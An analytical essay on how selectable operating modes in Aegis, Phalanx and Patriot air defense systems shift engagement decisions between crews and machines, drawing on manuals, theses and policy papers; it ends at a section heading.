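# Selectable operating modes of air and missile defense systems as autonomy levels in practice

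## Engagement steps, operating modes and autonomy levels

Air and missile defense systems detect aircraft, missiles, rockets or drones in flight and try to destroy them before they arrive. Each system links radars and computers to launchers or guns and has a crew. Aegis runs the air defense of US Navy cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that ships use against threats that get through the outer defenses. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system, and Iron Dome is Israel's defense against rockets. All of them have operating modes, which are settings people use to determine what the system does without human approval. In one mode the system selects a target and waits for an order to fire, while in another it fires unless someone stops it.

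Selectable operating modes make it hard to state how autonomous an air and missile defense system is. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for a Washington think tank, defines autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Many schemes for ranking weapons assume that each weapon has one degree of autonomy, but a Patriot battery has at least two, depending on the mode its operators select.

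### One engagement from start to finish

*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a US naval weapons textbook, describes a single engagement in which the steps are easy to tell apart. A guided missile cruiser is about 300 nautical miles off a hostile coast at two in the morning. The tactical action officer, who is responsible for the ship's weapons when the captain is away, is on watch.

Detection comes first. Equipment that listens for other radars picks up a signal and gives its direction, and soon afterwards the ship's long-range radar gets a faint return from the same bearing. A second, more precise radar then measures range, bearing and height repeatedly, so the computer can work out course and speed. The result is a track, the system's record of one object. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that advises the Navy on these systems,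 calls a track "the combat system's sum total knowledge of an individual object". The track holds position and speed, the kind of object and, where the system has one, an identity such as friend or foe. Every later step uses the track, which may not match what is in the sky.

Next the crew and the computer must identify the object. In the textbook example, the signal belongs to a type of attack aircraft that carries anti-ship missiles, which nearly settles the question. Identification is often harder in practice. A ship or battery can send a radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but a missing reply proves little because the transponder may be off or broken. Bath gives a commercial airliner and a harmless piece of debris as examples of what the system must not shoot at. He also shows why this step conflicts with all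 the others. The object's identity becomes more certain as it comes closer and the sensors collect more measurements, but waiting for that certainty leaves the crew less time to act.

Judging whether an aircraft is a threat is separate from identifying it. The officer in the story holds fire until the aircraft's radar stops searching and fixes on one target, a sign that a missile launch is near. Under the rules of engagement in force, that counts as hostile intent. He then chooses a surface-to-air missile, and the computer predicts where it can intercept the aircraft. He orders the launch, and the ship sends the missile steering commands in flight. The last step is assessment. The radar follows the aircraft down into the sea, and its signal stops. If it had flown on, the officer would have had to decide whether to shoot again.

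A US Navy specification for technical manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, lists the steps in the same order as the textbook, with tracking and identification first, then the evaluation of threats and their pairing with weapons, then engagement and its assessment. Officers call this the "detect-to-engage sequence" or the "kill chain". *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain*, an article from the Naval Postgraduate School, explains that the word "chain" fits because an interruption at any stage can break the whole process. The textbook's example is an easy case, since there is only one aircraft, it behaves like an attacker, and the officer has time to think. The chapter acknowledges that a single target is rare.

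### What a mode changes

Each engagement step can be done by a person, by a machine, or by a machine while a person checks. An operating mode assigns one of these arrangements to each step in the sequence. In practice the machine nearly always detects and tracks, and modes differ mainly in the later steps.

The contrast between semi-automatic and automatic modes is clearest in Patriot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defense, describes the system's decision cycle. The radar detects and classifies an object, the crew adds information from outside the system, and then either the crew or the system decides whether to fire. The modes differ in what happens if the crew does nothing. In semi-automatic mode the system holds fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic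 mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

The choice of mode affects more than the last engagement step. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must attend to a track before a missile launches, and so has at least a chance of noticing that the identity is wrong. In automatic mode, an identification error can lead to a launch without anyone having looked at the track.

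A mode can also be a set of rules rather than a switch. Combat systems on ships use what the Navy calls doctrine, which Bath describes as a collection of rules that define how the system will respond to sensor information. Under the Navy's manual specification, the crew enters some of these rules by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". The crew still exercises judgment, but does so before the tracks appear, and about a class of objects rather than a particular one on the screen.

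### Why automatic modes exist

The need for speed in air defense predates guided missile raids. Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces it in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* to the kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the fear of atomic bombers over the United States. The first response was SAGE, a continental network dating from the late 1950s. It gathered radar reports, built tracks and showed operators which defenses could reach the target, but the operators still gave the order. Patriot and Aegis, which entered service in the 1980s, added modes that can carry the sequence through to firing because, according to Work, large raids would overwhelm human operators.

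The time a defender has is the distance at which it first detects the threat divided by the threat's speed. A missile skimming the waves comes over the horizon of a ship's radar at roughly 25 km. From there, it arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second. These are round numbers for illustration and describe no particular system.

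If four missiles arrive together and the crew needs ten seconds to decide on each in turn, the decisions take 40 seconds. Against the slow missiles, the crew finishes with about 43 seconds to spare, but the fast ones arrive while it is still deciding on the third. These figures leave out the interceptor's flight time. If the interceptor must meet each missile at least 5 km out and takes five seconds to get there, the crew has about 62 seconds to decide in the slow case and 17 in the fast one. In 17 seconds it can complete only one of the four decisions.

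A commander could approve the engagement of a whole raid with one order instead of handling each missile separately, and ten seconds would then be enough for any number of missiles. This somewhat weakens the argument for a fully automatic mode, but an order that covers four tracks, three of which nobody has examined, is already close to fully automatic operation.

Seconds also buy second chances. Bath gives a simplified formula for the probability of destroying every missile in a raid:

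P = [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N

Here p is the chance that one layer of defense kills one missile, L is the number of layers that get a shot, and N is the number of missiles. With five missiles and p at 0.7, one layer stops the whole raid about 17% of the time, two layers 62% and three layers 87%. The formula treats shots as independent, which is not quite true in practice, but it is clear enough that more layers improve the odds. If a crew takes so long to decide that the outer layer can't fire, its odds drop to those of a defense with one fewer layer.

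Hawley, who is not enthusiastic about automatic modes, accepts them against ballistic missiles and saturation attacks. He considers a ballistic missile engagement too complex and too short for a person to take part directly, and thinks that in a saturation attack even supervisors can do harm if they control the system too tightly. He objects to using the same mode elsewhere. He calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and ambiguity is the main problem with ordinary aircraft. An aircraft first seen at 100 km and flying at 250 metres per second leaves 400 seconds, ample time for a person to check its identity again, and a mistake may destroy an airliner full of people. The best argument for a mode that people can change, rather than one fixed in the design, is that the same ship can face both problems in one watch.

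### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on autonomous weapons usually describe the crew's role by its position relative to a "loop". In Scharre and Horowitz's version, a human is in the loop when the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A human is on the loop when the machine can perform the function by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the machine performs the function and nobody can intervene. The operator is therefore in the loop during semi-automatic engagement and on the loop during automatic engagement. Work's example of a weapon with the human out of the loop is CAPTOR, a US deep-water mine of 1979 that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at them without human input.

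Autonomy labels apply to a system's individual functions. Scharre and Horowitz call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous without naming the task. In semi-automatic mode, for example, Patriot searches and tracks by itself but still has a human in the loop for firing.

Definitions also differ on borderline cases. For Hawley, control is in the loop when people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. An operator who approves whatever the computer proposes and has never refused a target is in the loop on Scharre and Horowitz's wording, because the machine waits for approval. It is doubtful that the same operator meets Hawley's definition. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a short primer for diplomats, instead call a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that a human has decided to engage, and autonomous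 if it selects and engages others. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Work points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not require a human in or on the loop throughout an engagement.

"On the loop" is the weakest of the three descriptions. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have human-supervised autonomous modes, which they say are for attacks that leave too little time for a human to respond. But a supervisor with no time to respond also has no time to veto, at least for the first shot. The supervisor can still stop the system after it has begun to go wrong, or take it out of automatic mode before the next raid. This control is useful, but it applies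 to a period of firing rather than to each missile. Hawley is more critical, saying that in his experience the official requirement of "positive human control" has sometimes meant little more than having someone present at the console.

### A ten-point scale, and the question it raises

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, contains the best-known scale for ordering such distinctions. The scale has ten levels. At the first, a person makes every decision. At the next three, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At the fifth, it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at the sixth, it does so unless the person stops it in time. From the seventh on, the person learns less and less about what the computer has done, until at the tenth the computer decides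 everything by itself.

Semi-automatic engagement fits the fifth level well, and automatic engagement fits the sixth, but a system whose crew can switch between them is hard to assign to a single level. Rating it by the highest level it can reach gives a battery whose commander never permits automatic fire the same rating as one that uses it daily. Rating it by its current mode produces a rating that changes whenever the crew switches modes and that describes the crew's choice as much as the weapon. An average of the two would describe a way of operating that never occurs. A single system can also automate different kinds of function to different degrees, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) built into its revision of the idea of levels. Whether a fixed level can still describe such systems depends a good deal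 on the factual question of how crews use their modes.

### What the sources can show

Manuals and technical descriptions explain what a setting is designed to do, but often say little about whether anyone uses it. Orders and regulations establish who may change a mode, though a crew under attack may not follow them. Official inquiries are the richest source because investigators can often draw on recorded data and witness testimony. However, governments open them when something has gone badly wrong, so they reveal little about uneventful use of the same mode. Combat reports cover successes as well as failures, but they seldom mention the mode and come mostly from armed forces and manufacturers with reputations to protect. Studies of crews show habits and training over years. Experiments can vary the degree of automation while holding everything else constant, but participants know that nobody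 will die.

Secrecy limits all of these. Armed forces classify the settings and thresholds they currently use, such as the speeds and heights that make a track eligible for automatic fire. Bath, for instance, explains what doctrine is for but doesn't print any working rules. Even unclassified papers can be hard to get. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, described a new edition of the US military's targeting doctrine that is unclassified but that the Pentagon has not released. The newest public edition dates from 2018. The public record is therefore best on older equipment and on accidents. For example, an outsider can find out which mode a Patriot battery was in on a particular day in 2003 but can learn almost nothing about a battery on duty now.

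## Manuals and descriptions: Aegis and Phalanx

An Aegis crew changes how much the system does by itself mainly by writing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. Each rule is a doctrine statement, and several can be in force at once. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes them as if-then statements that an operator enters at a console. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, wrote the paper at the Naval War College and expresses personal views, not the Navy's.

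The "if" part of a statement can test five kinds of fact about a track: its position (range, bearing and altitude), its motion (course, speed, whether it is approaching and how close it will pass), its assigned identity, its IFF response, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water. Montgomery takes this list from a 1987 article by John Gersh in the *Naval Engineers Journal*. If an officer knows that a friendly helicopter has a broken transponder, this has no effect on a statement until someone enters it, for example by changing the track's identity.

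Crews write many of their statements before they sail. According to Montgomery, they collect the characteristics of the threats they are likely to meet in a region, write some general statements and some for particular threats, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. At sea, the combat systems coordinator does this job in the combat information center, the room from which officers direct the ship's fighting. Calfee (2003), in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center*, describes the coordinator as directly responsible for entering, activating and deactivating Aegis doctrine, though regulations, not the system's design, determine whether the coordinator needs a superior's order first. Calfee was a Navy lieutenant at the Naval Postgraduate School. For his thesis, he built a computer simulation of the watch team, drawing on interviews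 with air defense experts at an Aegis training center in San Diego.

Aegis crews rewrite rules for each region, so they define many of the conditions for meaningful oversight themselves and may change them within a month. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, argues instead that these conditions are largely settled once a weapon enters service. It counts Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. The argument still partly holds for Aegis, because the designers decided which facts a rule can test and how the consoles show a track.

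### The five types of statement

Calfee sorts Aegis doctrine into five types. Three help the crew to identify aircraft and clear the screen, and two concern missiles.

IFF doctrine automatically sends identification queries to aircraft within ranges and bearings that the watch team sets. Without it, a sailor called the identification supervisor has to send them. In either case, people have to interpret the replies, whose meaning is not always obvious. Calfee lists five kinds of IFF query, which the Navy also calls modes. Both military and civilian aircraft answer Mode 3/A, so a reply to it does not prove that an aircraft is civilian. Mode 4 uses an encrypted signal to distinguish friendly military aircraft from all others.

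Identification doctrine goes further and assigns an identity to any track that fits values the watch team has chosen for altitude, speed, course and so on. Calfee says that crews typically use it for neutral aircraft such as airliners, which fly fairly predictably. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a broader function that can label a track friend, unknown or hostile. The hostile label matters because a missile rule can depend on a track's identity. If one rule marked certain tracks as hostile and another fired on hostile tracks, each might be sensible by itself, but together they would leave no person involved between the radar return and the launch. Montgomery interviewed operators from Aegis ships and traces much of their distrust of automatic engagement to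 the fallibility of radar and a poor understanding of how doctrine statements interact.

Drop-track doctrine removes false tracks, which weather and coastlines can create in large numbers and which take up the watch team's attention. According to Calfee, the system eliminates much of this clutter before it appears on the console. Kahn and colleagues describe the system removing tracks from the display, so someone may have seen them first. If the rule discards a real aircraft by mistake, the crew may have nothing on the screen to alert them to the error. Sheridan and Verplank's scale rises as the person learns less about what the system does, so a drop-track rule could rank above a rule that fires a missile while the crew watches.

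The two types of missile doctrine, which Calfee calls weapons doctrine, are Auto-Standard Missile (Auto SM) and Auto-Special. They are meant to save time and prevent human error when a track meets the crew's description of a hostile, imminent and dangerous threat. Calfee thinks they help most when the ship detects a threat late or the threat is closing fast.

People still have a good deal of work to do when all these rules are active. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track and can do it by hand while the system is in an automatic mode. In Calfee's watch team, the senior tactical action officer makes the final decision about what a contact is and whether to release weapons. But a person in the loop may also be applying an if-then rule, much as the computer does. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that directs officers to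 get as many air units as possible onto a contact that returns no IFF reply and, if time is short, to "assume that the contact is an enemy".

### What Auto SM does at the moment of firing

Published accounts agree that Auto-Special can fire without an order, but they disagree about Auto SM. According to Kahn and colleagues, in Auto SM the system identifies threatening targets and notifies users, who then engage them manually, while in Auto-Special it fires on threats that meet the set parameters unless a user halts it. On this account, engagement is semi-automatic in Auto SM and automatic in Auto-Special.

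Calfee writes that weapons doctrine will, depending on its specifications, either bring the missile system to the point where someone has only to press the fire button or complete the engagement by itself. He never assigns one outcome to Auto SM and the other to Auto-Special, and on the plainest reading a crew could set up either type in either way. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a sailor coming on watch can tell from the name of the active doctrine what will happen to a matching track. If Calfee's wording is exact, the sailor has to know how somebody else filled in the doctrine statement, which can easily lead to mode confusion, or acting on a wrong belief about what a mode will do.

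Kahn and colleagues' description of Aegis is better documented. It cites Calfee's thesis and the 1991 training manual that R. Stephen Howard wrote for the Navy, but cites them together for the whole list of functions, so it isn't clear which source supports which line. The split between the two types is missing from Calfee's passage, so it probably comes from the manual or from Kahn and colleagues' own reading of it. Calfee cites no Navy document for his passage on doctrine. He was able to talk to instructors and wrote twelve years after the manual, but he needed only a simplified, unclassified account for a simulation that included Auto-Special and none of the other types. Kahn and colleagues' account is probably the safer guide to what the names mean, though Calfee's gives reason to doubt that a type's name always determines what it does.

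Two well-known books add to the confusion. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), on which Montgomery draws, treats Aegis as able to run with a human on the loop. This is compatible with either account of Auto SM, since Auto-Special alone would make it true. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) lists four modes: semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. Singer writes that in casualty mode the system does whatever it can to keep the ship from being hit, which would make it the most autonomous setting.

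Casualty mode may be a fallback for a damaged system. In the Navy a casualty can be an equipment failure, and Calfee's simulated watch team reports a "casualty" when the radar or the missile launcher breaks down. The Navy's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)* also requires the chapter on engagements in a combat system manual to end with a section on reduced capability. Neither Calfee nor Kahn and colleagues list this mode. Singer's four modes also suggest a single setting for the whole ship, which is hard to reconcile with rules that apply to some tracks and not to others.

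### The Fire Inhibit Switch

Besides doctrine, Aegis ships have a Fire Inhibit Switch to control launches, a physical switch with a key that enables or disables the ship's vertical missile launchers. Montgomery, citing Scharre on the switch, writes that the Navy deliberately puts a human break before engagement both in the wording of the doctrine statements and in the switch. In Montgomery's terms, this reduces Aegis from a system with a human on the loop to one with a human in the loop.

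A statement applies only to the tracks that match it, while the switch applies to the launchers and so to every track. If an Auto-Special statement is active while the key is off, the ship can't launch a missile until someone turns the key, although its doctrine alone would suggest that it is automatic.

Montgomery thinks this caution has become dangerous, and opens the paper with an invented story to show why. A destroyer is sailing near a reef in the South China Sea that China has armed with anti-ship missiles. The key is off, as is normal in peacetime. Missiles arrive at three times the speed of sound, and by the time the crew hears the call to battle stations, the ship has less than five seconds left. The story illustrates the danger of waiting, but Montgomery chose the timings. Montgomery also acknowledges the opposite risk, that an accidental launch in those waters could look to China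 like an attack. How a crew should weigh these risks depends on how often the system would fire wrongly, and the Navy classifies the radar's error rate.

### One statement and three tracks

Suppose that a crew has one doctrine statement active, that it is of the Auto-Special kind, and that the launchers are enabled. The numbers here are invented. The statement reads:

*If a track is in the air, approaching, faster than 600 metres per second, lower than 100 metres, within 20 km and not answering IFF, then engage it.*

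Three tracks are on the screen at the same moment, all of them approaching.

| | Missile | Unidentified aircraft | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 900 m/s | 60 m/s | 240 m/s |
| Altitude | 20 m | 300 m | 10,000 m |
| Range | 19 km | 19 km | 60 km |
| IFF reply | None | None | Civilian code |
| Time to reach the ship | 21 seconds | 317 seconds | 250 seconds |
| Meets the statement? | Yes | No (speed, altitude) | No (speed, altitude, range, IFF) |
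| If the crew does nothing | The system fires | The system keeps tracking | The system keeps tracking |

The missile meets every condition, so the system carries the engagement through to launch and the crew, which is on the loop, can only stop it.

The unidentified aircraft does not send an IFF reply either, but it is too slow and too high to meet the statement's criteria. The crew has about five minutes to query it, warn it by radio and check whether it is emitting radar signals. The officers are in the loop in this case because they decide whether the aircraft is hostile and order any engagement. If they order one, the system calculates the intercept and helps guide the missile.

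The system detects and tracks the airliner, and a sailor sees its civilian reply and marks the track as neutral. The sequence ends there, and no part of the decision to fire has passed to the machine. The ship treats the airliner and the slow aircraft more like each other than like the missile, and the difference between the two aircraft comes from the crew's judgment, not from the statement. Still, the ship treats the three objects in three ways under one setting.

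The treatment also changes as the objects move. A sea-skimming missile that came over the horizon at 25 km would not have met the range condition at first, so the system would have left it to the crew, like the slow aircraft. About five and a half seconds later, it would have crossed the 20 km line and become a target for automatic fire without any action by the crew.

Small edits to the statements can greatly change how the system treats a track. If the crew lowers the speed threshold to 50 metres per second and raises the altitude limit to 500 metres, the slow aircraft meets the statement and the system fires on it, even though five minutes remain and perhaps nobody has looked at it. A status board showing "Auto-Special active" would not change. If the crew adds an identification statement for commercial traffic, the system labels the airliner, which then has the most automated identification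 of the three tracks and the least automated engagement. Turning the key off affects the missile most, because under the original settings it was the only track the system would have fired on without an order.

### Phalanx

Calfee describes Phalanx as a 20 mm gun that has its own radar and fire control system and fires 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute. Its modes range from completely automated to manual targeting and firing. In the watch team he describes, the missile systems supervisor fires both the gun and the ship's missiles once the officer who runs the ship's air defense authorizes it.

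The gun searches for targets, tracks one and fires. While it fires, its radar follows both the target and the rounds so the computer can keep correcting the aim. When the target is gone, the gun goes back to searching. In automatic mode it runs through this cycle without an order. In manual mode it waits for an operator to fire, and a hold-fire control stops it from shooting.

Popular descriptions of the gun also give its computer's criteria for picking targets. A contact has to be coming towards the ship, on a path that could hit it, and at a speed between set limits. The gun reportedly sends no IFF query, so it can tell friend from foe only by how a contact moves. These accounts are secondhand and omit the actual speed limits, so they deserve less weight than a manual. If they are right, the gun can barely distinguish an attacker from a friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship within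 the speed limits, and the crew has to protect that aircraft by choosing the right setting. Because the setting applies to the whole gun, a Phalanx crew has less precise control than an Aegis crew, which can write "not answering IFF" into a rule and leave the rule on.

Calfee's simulation shows why crews would want the automatic setting in an attack. He assumes the gun has a range of one nautical mile and a 50% chance of a hit, values set for an unclassified program rather than measured. A missile covers one nautical mile in about six seconds at 300 metres per second and in about two at 900. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun fires roughly 100 rounds in two seconds, and any time an operator takes to decide whether to fire reduces that number. Manual mode makes more sense for slow contacts or where friendly aircraft are likely to come close.

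The same simulation can show how the Aegis setting affects Phalanx. Calfee's ship launches two missiles at a target and two more if those miss, and he puts the chance of an intercept at 70%. If that is the chance for each missile, independent of the others, one pair lets 9% of attackers through and two pairs let through a little under 1%. If the crew takes so long to approve the first launch that there is no time for the second, about ten times as many attackers reach Phalanx. A cautious setting on Aegis therefore makes Phalanx more likely to have to fire, in the mode that leaves a person the least time to intervene.

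### What recent tests found

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports each year on how new versions of Aegis perform on ships at sea. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* for fiscal year 2024 raised concerns about hardware reliability and software stability in the Aegis Display System and the SPY-1 radar, and recommended that the Navy keep working on both. The fiscal year 2025 report contains the same concerns and recommendation.

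In the 2025 report, DOT&E judged a recent software version, Capability Package 22-1, "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and availability. Suitability means that a crew can keep a system working and use it in service. DOT&E assesses separately whether a system hits its targets, and that assessment is classified for this version. DOT&E had too little data to judge the wider group of versions to which this one belongs. In March 2025, tracking exercises with the cruiser USS Chosin revealed performance problems in Aegis and in the network through which ships share radar data. The newest version, Baseline 10, runs on the latest destroyers, and the Navy expects to be testing it until fiscal year 2028. During a missile defense test in March 2024, problems with the radar and the weapon system kept testers from collecting much of the data they wanted on Baseline 10.

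DOT&E does not mention doctrine statements in either report, and it gives the details of the failures only in classified ones. But a supervisor depends most on the radar and the display. The radar supplies the tracks that the system checks against the statements, and the display is where a person would notice that a statement had matched the wrong track. If the display failed with only semi-automatic rules in force, the crew could not approve firing on a track they could not see, and the ship would be slow to defend itself. If an Auto-Special statement were active, the system might keep engaging matching tracks that the crew could no longer see. The officers could still turn the key and stop every launch, but they would not know which of the tracks was a missile.

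## Manuals and descriptions: Patriot and Iron Dome

Patriot crews set switches rather than writing if-then rules as Aegis crews do. The engagement mode, automatic or semi-automatic, determines whether the system or an operator orders each launch. The identification mode, automatic or manual, determines whether the computer or an operator decides that a track is friendly or hostile. The crew can set the two modes independently, which gives four combinations. The launchers have a separate status.

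The most detailed public description of these switches is in the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual that the Army cleared for public release in 1994. It goes through an engagement almost button by button and leaves only the sensitive numbers to a classified companion volume, so it is a good guide to what the switches were meant to do. The manual describes Patriot as a weapon for shooting down aircraft. According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, later versions can also engage ballistic and cruise missiles, and 18 countries operate the system. A manual almost forty years old can't show how any of those countries sets its switches now.

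During an air battle, the battery's crew works from a single truck-mounted shelter, the engagement control station. One operator starts and monitors engagements, and a second makes sure the battery doesn't fire on friendly aircraft. A battalion station with similar consoles but no radar can direct up to six batteries.

### The identification switch

In automatic identification, the computer keeps a score for each track. Before the battle, officers enter criteria such as safe corridors for friendly aircraft and zones that aircraft must not enter. A track gains points when it meets a friendly criterion and loses them when it does something hostile. Every few seconds the computer converts the score into an identity: friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile.

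The crew can't change the points, but it can choose between three sets of them, for peacetime, increased alert and war. The Army classifies the values, so these numbers are invented. If a score of −50 or lower makes a track hostile, and entering a prohibited zone subtracts 30 points from an aircraft's score in the peacetime set and 60 in the wartime set, the same flight leaves the aircraft unknown in peacetime and makes it hostile in war. When the battery is in automatic engagement mode and may fire only on hostile tracks, the choice of set determines whether it fires on this aircraft, even if the crew moves neither of the two mode switches.

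In manual identification, every track starts as unknown and an operator assigns its identity. In both manual and automatic identification, a correct reply to the encrypted Mode 4 query makes the track a "true friend", although an operator can revoke that status. The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification in 1987 because, with well-chosen criteria, it was faster and more consistent than operators and left them free to handle unusual cases.

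Operators can overrule the computer, but marking a track as unknown during automatic identification only erases the previous label, and the computer then scores the track again. If an officer marks a track as unknown so that the crew will leave it alone until they know more, the computer could label it hostile a few seconds later.

### The engagement switch

In both engagement modes, the computer queues targets and ranks them mainly by what they threaten. It uses a list of up to 16 places to defend, each with a priority from 1 to 8, and checks the order of the queue every second. The battery does not defend itself unless someone puts it on the list.

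In semi-automatic mode, an operator works down the queue and presses a button to engage each target. In automatic mode, the system works down the queue by itself. If it can't engage the top target immediately, it may take the next one. The operator can still fire at a target manually.

The queue display has a column that counts down the seconds to launch. In semi-automatic mode, zero means that a missile fired now has a good chance of hitting. In automatic mode, the countdown shows how long is left before the system fires. An operator who is wrong about the mode could read the number correctly and still be wrong about what will happen at zero.

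The manual describes the two switches separately. Together they divide the work as follows.

| Identification | Engagement | What the computer does | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Automatic | Labels tracks, ranks targets and fires | Watch, correct labels and stop engagements |
| Automatic | Semi-automatic | Labels tracks and ranks targets | Check labels and order each launch |
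| Manual | Automatic | Ranks targets and fires on those that are eligible | Label tracks and stop engagements |
| Manual | Semi-automatic | Ranks targets | Label tracks and order each launch |

The weapons control status also determines which tracks the system may fire on automatically. Under "weapons free", it can fire automatically on hostile and unknown tracks. Under "weapons tight", it can do so only on hostile ones. Under "weapons hold", it does not fire automatically, though an operator may still engage a hostile track by hand. The system never fires automatically on a track labelled as a friend.

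Manual identification with automatic engagement is a fairly cautious compromise under weapons tight, because a person decides what each track is, although pressing "hostile" then has much the same effect as ordering a launch. Under weapons free, it is the least cautious of the four combinations. Every track starts as unknown, and unknown tracks are eligible for engagement, so the system can fire on an aircraft before anyone has labelled it. A last IFF query before launch offers some protection. A valid Mode 4 reply cancels the engagement, and a valid reply in one of two other modes puts it on hold. But the system skips this check if the IFF equipment is out of order.

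Conversely, a battery in automatic mode under weapons hold can't fire without an operator, so in practice it is semi-automatic. Officers can also give parts of the sky different statuses. They might put a refueling area for friendly aircraft under weapons hold and the surrounding airspace under weapons tight. The battery would then treat aircraft in the two areas differently under one setting, as can happen on an Aegis ship.

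### Launcher status and type of target

A Patriot launcher can be ready to fire or on standby in any engagement mode. According to Hawley, commanders in Iraq in 2003 used this after a Patriot battery had shot down a British aircraft. They had batteries stay in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still choose targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave commanders a chance to review the system's choice.

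In semi-automatic mode, bringing a launcher to ready is only preparation, because an operator still has to order the shot. In automatic mode, the first available launcher may fire as soon as it is ready, at a target the system has already chosen. The same radio order to make launchers ready is therefore a precaution for a battery in semi-automatic mode and permission to fire for one in automatic mode. Turning the Aegis launch key can have the same effect.

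In 1987 the U.S. Army described a single engagement switch for all targets. Ballistic missiles seem to have had a separate setting by 2003, because Hawley writes that some batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". His wording suggests that a crew could let the system fire on missiles by itself while keeping control of shots at aircraft, but he doesn't explain how the setting worked or what those batteries would have done about aircraft.

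The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85* (1997), a field manual for Patriot battalions and batteries, has one layout for defense against ballistic missiles, one for aircraft, and two for a mix of both. In the missile-only layout, batteries point their radars towards the source of the missiles and stand no more than 20 km apart. They engage aircraft only if a higher authority directs it and it doesn't distract them from the missiles. The radar detects aircraft at a shorter distance when it is searching for missiles. The layouts determine where batteries stand and where their radars point, but not who orders a launch.

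A separate setting for missiles would largely answer the complaint that Patriot engages aircraft in a mode suited to missiles. But the computer classifies the tracks, so a battery set to fire automatically only on ballistic missiles will also fire on anything misclassified as one, as happened in one of the 2003 shootdowns.

### How the advice on automatic mode changed

A systems engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational US defense against ballistic missiles, which was in service only briefly in the 1970s. This account rests on one conversation, but the engineer was in a position to know. Once it had permission to start, Safeguard engaged targets more or less by itself. This made sense for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else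 to hit and a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry in a nuclear war. Patriot operates lower down, among airliners and friendly aircraft.

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army first fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be its normal mode. The studies supported the opposite view, at least for aircraft, and Hawley says the first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The designers had included it because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

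Three years later, the official advice was the reverse. In its 1987 manual, the U.S. Army called automatic "the preferred engagement mode for Patriot" because it expected future conflicts to be intense. Either the Army changed its mind between 1984 and 1987, or it was giving different advice in different places. The manual told operators to choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so some units may have forbidden a mode that the Army as a whole preferred. The June 1984 edition that this manual replaced might show whether there was ever a written ban.

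Hawley was writing from memory, more than thirty years later, about an argument in which he had taken a side. The manual is clearly the better evidence for 1987, but his account is the only evidence for 1984. He presents the 1991 Gulf War as the time when the Army came to rely on automatic mode, but the Army had already recommended that mode in the 1987 manual, originally for large air raids. Patriot had no ability to stop ballistic missiles until an upgrade in 1988.

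Patriot seemed to prove itself in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. It was the first time the system had fired on ballistic missiles in combat. Hawley does not discuss how many Scuds it stopped. He mentions several anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, caused by errors in classifying and identifying tracks, and says the Army paid them little attention because it was so pleased with the system.

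In 1992 Hawley drafted a paper in which he warned against relying on automatic mode, but it was not published at the time. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a version of that draft, came out after the shootdowns it might have helped to prevent. According to Hawley, the Army believed before the 2003 war that crews should trust the system without question.

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual is more cautious than this. The Army recommends "management by exception", in which controllers above the battery stop forbidden engagements instead of trying to direct every one. This is much like automatic mode, applied to whole units. But the Army also tells Patriot units to expect tight central control whenever friendly aircraft dominate the sky, as they did over Iraq in 2003, because of the risk of fratricide. The Army recognized the danger in its doctrine, even if Hawley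 is right that its training and general attitude did not reflect it.

### Is automatic mode all-or-none?

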